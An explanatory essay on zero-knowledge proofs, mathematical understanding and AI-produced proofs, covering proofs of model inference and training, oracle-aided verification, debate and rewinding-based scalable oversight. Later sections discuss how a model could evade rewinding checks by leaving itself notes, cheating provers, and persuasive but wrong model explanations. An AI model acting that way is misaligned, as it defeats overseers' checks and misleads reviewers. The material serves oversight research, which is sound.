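Someone who checks one of Ilango's proofs can explain why she believes the theorem, but not why it is true. A calculator's user is in a similar position. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, imagines being told that 131 times 137 is four million. A calculator would show that the product is 17,947, but Buzzard can reject the answer without one because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. He describes understanding something as being able to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

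### What understanding adds to knowledge

Suppose that $p$ is true because of $q$. According to the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why $p$ is true can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, work out $p$ from $q$, and do the same in similar cases. Unlike a pupil who has only memorised the words "because both numbers are odd", a pupil who understands Buzzard's point can tell at once that 133 times 139 isn't 20,000, and can see that the point doesn't apply if one of the numbers is even.

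Hills and many others conclude that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. In a common example, a father tells his small daughter that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. If he is reliable, she now knows why it burned down. But she can't say how faulty wiring starts a fire or what would have prevented this one, and to understand the fire she would have to grasp that connection herself.

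Sliwa, in *Understanding and Knowing*, replies that understanding is just knowledge. On this view, the daughter only needs to know more about wires and heat. An adult who already knows these things might understand as soon as someone mentions the wiring. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, defends the distinction, arguing that we judge whether someone knows something by how she came to believe it, and whether she understands it by what she has achieved.

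The dispute matters less for zero-knowledge proofs, because both sides are discussing a listener who is told the reason. The verifier in a zero-knowledge proof learns only that the claim is true, as if the father had said only that the house burned down. Neither side would say that this is enough to understand why the claim is true.

Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof of what became his Last Theorem, but no room for it. Longworth (2015), in *In the Margins*, asks whether anyone could have known the theorem by taking Fermat's word for it before Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. There was some reason to doubt Fermat, who also claimed to have proved that $2^{2^n}+1$ is always prime. Leonhard Euler later found that 641 divides the number for $n=5$. A zero-knowledge proof would have removed the need to trust Fermat. But Longworth points out that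 testimony may also fail to provide things other than knowledge, such as mathematical ability and understanding, and a zero-knowledge proof wouldn't have provided these either. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The most unhelpful possible way to prove something* predicts that mathematicians "would be incensed" if someone proved the Riemann hypothesis with a zero-knowledge proof.

### Thurston and the empty field

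Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. He compared counting theorems to the mistake of a beginner who prints the first 10,000 primes and then realizes she didn't want a list.

As a young man, William Thurston proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published at least the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians began to leave the field, although many interesting questions remained. He thought one reason was that his papers relied on background and insights that few readers shared. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent about 1,200 people notes in which he tried to convey how he thought about these spaces. Thurston hadn't hidden his proofs about foliations, so publishing a complete proof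 isn't enough to make others understand it.

Thurston wrote the essay partly in self-defence, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited his work as an example of speculative mathematics. People who quote him often forget this context, according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026). In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that such a powerful mathematician should be careful about generalising from his own experience. They also thought he wanted less emphasis on rigour, although he had written that he didn't want to weaken the standard of proof.

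### From computing to understanding

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help the verifier compute anything it couldn't compute before. So if understanding always brings new abilities, such as explaining the claim or solving a similar problem, the proof can't bring understanding.

We can test this argument with an imaginary examination. One group of people takes part in real sessions in which a prover shows that a graph is three-colourable. Another group reads records made by the simulator, and we assure them that the claim is true. An examiner, who may have an answer key, then asks everyone why the graph has a three-colouring and sets similar problems. If the first group did noticeably better, the examination would distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, which no efficient test can do. This assumes that the people and the examiner can't do anything an efficient program couldn't. It also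 assumes that understanding shows in the answers, so the argument doesn't cover insight that never affects what a person can say or do.

However, a message can convey no knowledge in the cryptographers' sense and still explain something. For example, Buzzard's remark about odd numbers doesn't help a listener compute anything new, because anyone can multiply 131 by 137, but it does explain why four million can't be right. Similarly, a prover could start every session by reading out the same textbook on graph theory. The protocol would still be zero-knowledge, because the simulator could have the textbook in its code, but the verifier might understand a great deal more. In the examination, both groups would benefit equally from the textbook.

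The definition of zero knowledge therefore rules out conveying an explanation only when the explanation varies from claim to claim and is hard to find. For a single theorem it rules out nothing, because a simulator can have the theorem's proof written into it. Blum's protocol still keeps the idea of a proof secret, because we can write its simulator without knowing the proof.

Inferring understanding from new abilities fails more often than the reverse. For example, the prime factors of a 600-digit number let a verifier compute square roots modulo that number and show that it is composite. But they don't explain why the number has these factors rather than others, if there is anything to explain, and they don't help factor the next number.

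### A counterexample without a story

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, is non-zero wherever the map can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomials undo the whole map, so the map can't send two points to the same place.

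On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map, which sends $(x,y,z)$ to

$$\begin{aligned}
f_1&=(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
f_2&=y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
f_3&=2x-3x^2y-x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but the map sends the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. For example, at the second point $f_3$ is $2+4.5-6.5=0$. The map is a witness that the conjecture is false, and anyone can check it with some patience.

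Buzzard said that by the next morning someone had checked the counterexample in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it independently in another system, Isabelle. But nobody could say where it came from. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

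Terence Tao explained that the example looked so strange because a general map of this degree has 360 coefficients, while 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must all vanish to leave a constant. A blind search would almost certainly have failed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Tao's reconstruction left one "miracle" without a fully satisfactory geometric explanation. Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, agreed that the example was easy to verify but its origin was hard to see.

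An explanation soon followed. David Speyer found on 23 July that the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026). Gao extended this idea to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wanted to understand how someone could have found a counterexample without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows one way, using elementary mathematics. The conjecture is still open in dimension two.

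Constructing new examples is the kind of ability that Hills associates with understanding. But a family of infinitely many counterexamples appeared on 20 July, three days before Speyer's explanation, so this ability alone may not be enough for understanding. AI helped explain the result as well as find it. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric description of the map one day after the announcement.

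### Proofs too long to take in

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing it to a large number of cases and having a computer check them. Anyone can inspect the cases, but there are too many to keep in mind, and together they don't reveal a simple reason why four colours are enough.

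Thurston thought the controversy over this proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought mathematicians wanted a proof that people could understand, as well as to know that the theorem was true. But Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* reports that confidence in the theorem grew as mathematicians produced a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997 and a fully machine-checked one in 2005. Buzzard says that people were once very upset but now accept the proof, which is in the textbooks. This suggests that doubt mattered more than Thurston allowed, since the 2005 check made the proof more certain but no easier to understand.

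A formal check can sometimes lead to understanding, though. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his theorems. Its proof had obsessed him for much of the previous year, and he still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze wrote during the project that he hadn't understood why his argument worked until the team had to formalise some convex geometry. He then realised that the key step turned a non-convex problem into a convex one.

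This insight came from people who were writing the formal proof. If a program does that work, people may have less chance to learn from it. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that Sidharth Hariharan and his colleagues were formalising Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions when an AI system finished the work. They had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the work. The system then turned Viazovska's joint paper on 24 dimensions into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Mathematicians already understood the proof from the paper, and few would try to learn it from the code.

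David Bessis, a former mathematician, worries that proofs written in Lean code will deprive readers of the insights they usually get from proofs. François Charton, who works for an AI company, answers that software can translate a Lean proof back into sketches and ordinary language. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), which reports both views, also describes an AI proof that was easy to understand. The proof took less than a page to settle a question of Paul Erdős's that people had worked on for 60 years. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University thought it elegant enough for the imaginary book in which Erdős said God keeps the best proofs.

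### What one bit can be worth

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and he conjectured that for every $\varepsilon>0$ the maximum is below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for large enough $n$. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and explains how it relates to earlier work. Its explicit exponent exceeds 1 by only about $6\times10^{-38}$, but this is enough to refute the conjecture.

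The proof generalises the square grid. We can treat the grid's points as complex numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. Richer number systems give grids whose points have more coordinates, each a complex number. Some of these grids contain very many points at which every coordinate has absolute value 1. Adding such a point to any other grid point moves each coordinate by exactly one unit. If we keep only one coordinate of each point, we get points in the plane with a great many pairs exactly one unit apart. Will Sawin, one of the authors, explains that this was easy to miss because a grid from any other fixed number system gives the same bound as the square grid, so people had no reason to try an endless series of such systems.

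Here experts could see almost immediately why the claim was true. Arul Shankar called the proof very "human". Thomas Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but it didn't introduce any powerful new geometric tools. Machine checks have since supported the result. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version of 14,831 lines and an independent one of roughly 33,000. Both assume the same two older theorems without proving them.

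Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits and the reconstruction takes time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k+t$, since an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be "look for a counterexample". This is a single bit, but Gowers thinks it should count as more than one because almost everyone believed the conjecture.

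A zero-knowledge proof that the conjecture was false would have provided this hint. The hint would save little computation, because a verifier could have searched for both a proof and a counterexample. But people have limited time and have to choose what to work on. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI proof. Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that the hint might not have been enough. He had looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger number systems, but found the approach too daunting. Even so, a proof that explains nothing can help people decide where to look for an explanation.

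### More proofs than explanations

In August 2026 OpenAI reported solving ten long-open problems for roughly $2,000 each, with manuscripts and Lean proofs. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and human understanding its product. He welcomes that anyone can check the proofs without the company's permission. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant, and the laborious work of explaining a result and connecting it to others remains. Collas notes that the written account of one of the ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, relies on an unrefereed preprint.

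On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, written by a model it had not released. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians still have to find out whether the results without a formal proof are true before they can ask why.

Buzzard accepts proofs that no single person fully understands, such as papers with 20 authors who each understand only their own part. But each part of such a paper has at least one person who can explain it, which may not be true of a manuscript written by a model. The Jacobian counterexample had an explanation within days, partly because it settled a famous problem and many experts studied it at once. Most of the 722 manuscripts are unlikely to get so much attention, and some may remain unexplained because nobody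 has tried to explain them.

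## Can the work of an AI system be checked in zero knowledge?

Anyone can check a Lean proof without trusting the model that wrote it. A company that wants to keep the proof secret can use the colouring protocol to convince others that it has one. But most AI output has no such proof. Nobody can write a formal proof that a medical assessment is sound or a contract is well drafted. For these outputs, a company can prove something weaker in zero knowledge, such as which model produced them. It can also bring in an outside judge, but this is much harder to combine with secrecy.

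### Proving which model ran

A company that sells access to a language model usually keeps the model's weights secret. These billions of numbers determine how the model responds. A customer who pays for a large model may worry that the company is running a cheaper one. To reassure him, the company can publish a commitment to the weights, then prove that some weights match the commitment and turn his input into the output he received. Running a model is a fixed series of arithmetic steps, so this claim is in NP, with the weights as the witness.

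Practical systems work directly with the arithmetic instead of translating it into a graph. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a design in which the company makes a separate proof of about 7 kB for each layer of the network, so several machines can work on different layers at once. The company also publishes a hash of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next, so the customer can check that the proofs fit together. Finally, the customer compares the commitment with the one the company announced for the model.

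These proofs have become much faster to make. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by the time they need per parameter and token (a word or piece of a word). zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and a newer zero-knowledge system, FlashProve, takes 0.56. At these rates, 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 13 billion parameters per token would take zkLLM about six and a half minutes and FlashProve about seven seconds. FlashProve ran on a faster processor, so better methods account for only part of the difference.

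*Sable* introduces a system that takes between 0.48 and 0.75 picoseconds on a model with 32 billion parameters. The system isn't zero-knowledge yet, but it proves every rounding step exactly, whereas zkLLM approximates some functions.

A company can save far more time if it is willing to reveal a small part of its model with each proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol in which the company commits to all the intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only those along a path through the network. The customer can check the opened values, which include some of the model's weights, in about 12 milliseconds.

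### Proving how a model was trained

A commitment prevents the company from switching models later, but the company could have committed to a poor model. A proof about the model's training can help with this.

Proofs about training are harder to make than proofs about running the finished model, because training takes far more computation and often involves random choices, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. One approach is to prove that every change to the weights followed the declared procedure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model, as the natural starting point because the company may change only a small part added to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that, without revealing the training examples, shows that the company used only permitted ones, skipped no updates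 and kept to the declared settings, within a tolerance for rounding.

A company can instead prove only that its finished model performs as well as it says. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the company proves that a committed model reaches a stated score on a given text. For a text of 512 tokens, producing the proof takes from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it takes less than half a second. Some of these figures are interpolations rather than measurements. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. The length of the training doesn't affect these times, because the proof doesn't show how the model was trained.

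Auditors may also have questions that nobody thought of during training. A system called ZkAudit lets a company commit to its training data and weights, and prove that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can later ask for the result of running any program on the hidden data and weights, such as one that counts the training documents from a particular website.

### A flawless proof of a wrong answer

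Proofs of inference and training show that a computer did what a company said it would do, but not that the output is correct. If a model multiplies 131 by 137 and gets four million, the company can still give a valid proof that the announced model produced this answer. Even a proof that the model scores well on an auditor's test gives little information about any one answer. A proof of inference is most useful to someone who already has reasons to trust the model, such as a hospital that has tested it and wants to be sure that nobody has replaced it.

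An AI system can prove that an answer is correct if correctness is an ordinary mathematical claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe earlier work by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum on self-proving models, which are trained to give an interactive proof with each answer. Soundness holds for every question, so the model will almost never convince the verifier of a wrong answer. Completeness has to hold only on average, so the model may be unable to prove some correct answers. The method works only for claims that already have an interactive proof, which excludes claims such as "this employee is fit to work at heights".

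### When the check needs a judge

In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, an AI system reads an employee's medical records and concludes that he is fit to work at heights. His employer wants to be sure that the conclusion is sound, but that depends on a physician's judgement of the records, and the employee doesn't want to hand them over. In another example, a company claims that a molecule designed by an AI system has certain useful properties. A business partner could test this in a laboratory, but she would need a sample, which she could analyse to discover the molecule's secret structure.

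They model the physician or laboratory as an oracle $f$. A public checking program $D$ receives the published claim $x$ and the hidden witness $w$, such as the medical records. It puts questions to the oracle and then accepts or rejects. The AI system, acting as the prover, has to convince the verifier that there is some $w$ for which

$$D^f(x,w)=1.$$

The claim $x$ must say whose records it is about. Otherwise the records of any healthy person would do as a witness.

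The usual translation into a graph doesn't work here, because the checking program doesn't determine the oracle's answers and can only get them by asking. In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it remains true when everyone has access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. As Chen and colleagues note, the theorem that every claim in PSPACE has an interactive proof doesn't relativize. They also report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute thinks a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

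### The row the verifier has to read

Chiesa and colleagues proved that no zero-knowledge protocol works for every oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had earlier ruled out general protocols in which the verifier does much less work than the checking program. The new theorem applies even if the verifier can work much longer than the program.

The proof uses a random oracle, whose answers are chosen by coin tosses once and then fixed. We use the oracle to fill a table with $2^m$ rows and $m$ columns. Each row has a label of $m$ bits, and the entry in row $w$ and column $i$ is the first bit of the oracle's answer to the question $(w,i)$. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is the label of such a row. In a simplified version of the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means that the molecule passed.

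Anyone who has the label can check the claim with $m$ questions. Without it, one can only try row after row, and each row has a $2^{-m}$ chance of being all zeros. For $m=100$, the search is hopeless. There may also be no such row at all, which happens with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^m}\right)^{2^m}\approx 0.37.$$

Suppose that some protocol for this claim is complete and sound. A cheating prover picks a label at random and runs the honest prover's program with that label as the witness. When the program queries the oracle, the cheating prover passes on the real answer, except that it replaces every entry in the chosen row with a zero. Here is an example with $m=3$ and the chosen label 101.

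| Label | Real table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 010 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 011 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 100 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 101 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The claim is false because the real table has no all-zero row, so the verifier, who queries the real oracle, must almost always reject. In a second session, the oracle itself gives the altered answers to both the prover and the verifier. The claim is now true and the prover is honest, so the verifier must almost always accept.

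The honest prover's program gets its answers from the altered table in both sessions. Suppose the verifier also tosses the same coins in both. Unless it queries row 101, it receives the same messages and oracle answers, and so reaches the same decision. But it must almost always reach opposite decisions in the two sessions. It must therefore almost always query row 101, and to do so it needs the label 101, which is the witness.

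Nobody cheats in the second session, and the altered table is as likely to be the oracle's real table as any other table with exactly one all-zero row. So in honest sessions the verifier regularly ends up with a witness that it couldn't have found alone. The protocol is therefore not even witness hiding, let alone zero-knowledge.

In numbers, let $\alpha$ be the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim, $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a false one, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that it comes away with a witness. Then

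$$\alpha+\beta+\varepsilon\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{1}{2^m}\right)^{2^m}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 per cent, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.35. This argument could not give a much higher bound, because it counts only tables with exactly one all-zero row, which occur with probability 0.37. For these tables, the verifier learns the witness about 95 per cent of the time.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all oracles, but a particular oracle may be easier. In real tests, similar molecules often behave alike, so the results aren't independent coin tosses, and a protocol for one kind of test might exploit this. Still, the difficulty in the proof is realistic, because a partner who wants to confirm a test result by repeating the test has to submit the molecule.

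### Why debate doesn't help

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one system misreports what the oracle said, its opponent can point to the false answer. The judge then has to put only that question to the oracle, which can save a great deal of work. The earlier theorem about quick verification therefore does not apply to debate, as long as one system is honest.

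A debate between two systems doesn't avoid the theorem about secrecy. If both systems have the witness, the dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the system defending the claim has it, the witness has to stay hidden from the opponent and the judge together, since they may cooperate. Chiesa and colleagues combine the honest opponent and the judge into a single verifier that runs both of their programs. This gives a protocol with one prover that is as complete and sound as the debate. Its verifier sees exactly what the opponent and the judge together saw, so by the theorem it will often learn the witness.

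This argument works only if the honest opponent is an efficient program, because otherwise the combined verifier wouldn't be efficient. Real AI systems have to be efficient anyway.

### Signed answers

The verifier had to read the witness's row because it could check an oracle's answer only by asking the same question again. Digital signatures provide another way to check. Chiesa and colleagues have the physician or laboratory sign each answer together with the question, and the protocol then works as follows.

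1. The prover runs the checking program on the hidden data and keeps a list of the questions, the answers and the signatures.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that it has some data and a list for which the program accepts and all the signatures are valid.
3. The verifier checks this proof, for which it needs the signer's public key but no answers from the oracle.

An ordinary program can run $D$ with the listed answers and check the signatures, so the statement in step 2 is in NP and the usual methods apply. A prover can no longer cheat by replacing a row with zeros, because it can't sign the zeros. More generally, the proof in step 2 is an argument of knowledge, so an extractor can recover the list from any prover that succeeds. If the claim is false, the list must contain a wrong answer with a valid signature, which means someone forged a signature. The construction assumes only that there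 are hash functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The verifier's work stays small even when the checking program runs for a long time.

In return, everyone has to trust the signer. The signer sees the questions, which may contain the medical records or the structure of the molecule, and must keep them private. The signer must also guard the signing key and sign only genuine answers. This may be acceptable for the employee if a physician was going to read his records anyway. The employer has more reason to worry, especially if the people who run the AI system choose the physician. The employer learns that the physician's answers support the conclusion, but not what they were.

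Another weakness is that the model treats the oracle as a function with one fixed answer to each question. A real physician may answer differently on another day or when the question is worded differently. A prover could then ask several times and use only the most favourable answer. The construction's signer reuses the old signature when a question is repeated, but a reworded question counts as a new one.

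The protocol is deniable, so an employer who has been convinced can't use the record to convince a regulator, who would need a separate session with the prover. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) independently uses signed oracles for the opposite purpose, to produce a certificate that any user or auditor can check, even after the oracle is no longer available. The certificate is designed to be short rather than secret. Because an AI system may work with someone for weeks, the prover can update the certificate after each step without repeating the earlier ones. The construction assumes that large systems of linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve.

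### Spot checks without signatures

Chen and colleagues require the computation to be $\varepsilon$-robust, instead of using signatures or a second AI system. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. They consider this a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every single answer wouldn't mean much. Taking the majority answer across several people, or several wordings of the question, can often make a task robust.

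Suppose a computation is robust to changes in up to 10 per cent of the answers. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers, and proves that they lead to the claimed output. If the output is wrong, more than a tenth of the listed answers must be wrong. The verifier can then find at least one of them with 99 per cent probability by asking the oracle 44 random questions from the list, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. The table computation isn't robust in this way, because with 100 columns, changing one answer in a hundred can turn a failing row into a passing one.

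This version is only an argument. Chen and colleagues also give a proof that is sound against any prover, but the verifier does more work, particularly when later questions depend on earlier answers. If the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, the computation doesn't need to be robust, and one question is enough. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal a false list of answers.

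Spot checks save the verifier work but don't protect the hidden data, because the verifier sees the questions it checks. As Chiesa and colleagues point out, a single question about whether a molecule binds to its target may reveal the molecule's entire structure.

The prover also mustn't learn in advance which answers the verifier will check, or it could make only those correct. Goldwasser and Kalai's certificates for robust computations therefore need a secret key that hides the choice, and only someone with the key can check the certificates. They proved that a verifier without a secret key or random choices can't, in general, check robust computations with a short setup and only a few questions. This is true even for a program that takes the majority of the oracle's answers.

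*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the commitment with rewinding. A verifier who runs an AI model on their own computer can save the model's state and restore it later. The verifier lets the model work out the whole list, asks for one entry, restores the state from before the question and asks for another entry. The model doesn't remember the other questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. This fails if the model can leave itself notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

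In their experiment, the oracle was a small program that recognises handwritten digits from six pixels. The largest computation queried it about 67 million times. The verifier needed about 76 queries to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong result to $2^{-40}$, and after some preparation it took an eighth of the time of the full computation. The method uses no cryptography. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because many proof systems depend on discrete logarithms on elliptic curves being hard to compute, and some recent results found by AI, which are still under review, would make them easier.

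Anyone who can rewind the prover in a proof of knowledge can extract the secret. This method therefore suits a company checking its own model, but not one that wants to convince a customer without revealing its data.

### Training a prover not to leak

People designed all of these protocols. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) instead trained neural networks to find their own way of communicating. A weak verifier network learns from labelled examples to tell true claims from false ones, with help from a stronger, untrusted prover.

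To make the conversation zero-knowledge, Hammond and Adam-Day add two more networks, a second verifier and a simulator. The second verifier is trained to have conversations with the prover that are hard to imitate. The simulator receives the claim and the correct verdict, and is trained to imitate those conversations without the prover. They measure the difference between real and simulated conversations in the same way as the distance between two programs' outputs, and use the largest difference across all claims. Training penalises the prover in proportion to this difference, which encourages it to send only messages that the simulator could have produced. The simulator must also imitate conversations about false claims, which the usual definition of zero knowledge doesn't require.

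Hammond and Adam-Day proved that if a suitable zero-knowledge proof exists and training reaches a certain kind of equilibrium, the networks will have found such a proof. In this equilibrium, the prover and the first verifier choose their strategies before the other two do, taking into account how those two will respond.

They tested the idea on graph isomorphism, using 10,000 random graphs of about ten vertices each. As they increased the weight of the penalty, the average difference between real and simulated conversations tended to fall. The penalty seems to have some effect, but this is far from showing that the prover leaks nothing.

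The definition takes the worst case over all claims, but the experiment measured an average, which could be low even if the prover leaks a lot about a few graphs. The definition also covers every verifier of limited power, while the experiment tested the prover against only the one produced by training. A better attacker might learn more, and the experiment doesn't establish that training reached the equilibrium the theorem requires. The graphs are also so small that an ordinary program could settle each question without a prover, so any secrecy holds only relative to networks that Hammond and Adam-Day deliberately kept weak.

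A more realistic experiment trained language models to check whether a Python program meets its specification, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The best protocols made the verifier about 11 per cent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. But the leakage results cover only the graphs, so they don't show whether a language model can learn to convince a verifier that a program works without giving away anything else about it.

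## What follows for oversight meant to build human understanding?

Hammond and Adam-Day had to penalise their prover to discourage it from revealing more than the verdict to the verifier. People who want AI systems to explain their work have the opposite aim. They hope that someone who reviews a model's answers for a year will understand the subject, or the model, better than before. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a reviewer can get nearly every verdict right without gaining that understanding.

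### The registrar's exams

Suppose a university has three exam slots, and no student may have two exams in the same slot. If we draw a vertex for each exam and join two vertices whenever some student takes both exams, a valid timetable is a three-colouring of the graph. For each department in turn, a model claims that a valid timetable exists, and a registrar accepts or rejects the claim. We reward both whenever her verdict is right.

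The model could show the registrar each timetable and explain how it found it, perhaps by placing the exams with the most clashes first, or it could use the colouring protocol with locked boxes. Her verdicts would be right almost every time with either method, so the rewards would be nearly the same. But after 1,000 departments, a registrar who heard the explanations could probably draw up a timetable herself, while one who only opened boxes might be unable to produce any of the timetables she approved.

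The same holds whenever the reward depends only on the verdict and the truth, because exchanges that lead to the same verdicts then earn the same reward. If the commitments are secure, a model that has the witnesses can earn nearly the full reward for any claims in NP while teaching the reviewer only that the claims are true. So a high reward does not guarantee that reviewers have understood anything.

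Even the registrar with the boxes may learn a little, since zero knowledge doesn't hide the verdicts. After 1,000 verdicts, she might notice that no approved department has four exams that all clash with one another.

### Leaks and persuasion

The argument shows that reviewers could learn nothing, not that they will learn nothing. The colouring protocol hides the colouring only because the prover locks every box, opens just two and reshuffles the colours each time. Ordinary explanations have no such precautions. If a model defends a timetable by showing it to reviewers, they learn the timetable, and the model's answers to follow-up questions may reveal how it made it. Training on verdicts alone rewards neither secrecy nor teaching, so reviewers will probably learn something by accident, though nobody measures how much.

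The comparison also fails on soundness. The registrar can rely on the boxes because a theorem limits what any cheating prover can achieve, but no such theorem exists for an argument in plain language. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking study by Si and others in which explanations from language models made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. A persuasive explanation may therefore leave a reader with neither understanding nor a true belief.

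However, the lack of a theorem also makes correct verdicts better evidence of a reviewer's understanding. If there is no mechanical check to carry out, she has to judge each argument on its merits. If she keeps judging correctly in unfamiliar cases, she probably understands the subject, although she may only have learned to recognise the style of good answers.

### When a verdict is enough

Zhang and colleagues defend "verifiability without transparency." A person questions a language model about a fixed claim and checks the details it supplies. Each passed check adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold, and rejects it if any check fails. Requests for clarification may help the person choose the next check, but they don't count as evidence. A check counts only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass it.

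One of their examples is Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for matrix products. Suppose a model claims that a 10-by-10 table of numbers, $C$, is the product of two others, $A$ and $B$. The usual way to compute the product takes 1,000 multiplications. Instead, the reviewer can pick some of the columns of $C$ at random and add them up. She then adds up the same columns of $B$ and multiplies the result by $A$, which takes only 100 multiplications. If $C$ is right, the two results agree. If $C$ is wrong, they differ for at least half of the possible choices of columns.

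A human reviewer, unlike an ordinary verifier, sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she slips in one check out of 50. A wrong table then passes each check with probability at most 0.52, so it survives five checks at most 4 per cent of the time and ten checks at most 0.15 per cent. But a slip can also make her reject a correct table. She may accept a correct table only 90 per cent of the time with five checks and 82 per cent with ten, so more checks aren't always better. Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks meet the targets for both kinds of error but one large check requiring the same total effort doesn't. Their figures for mental effort are assumptions, and their simulations used language models in place of people.

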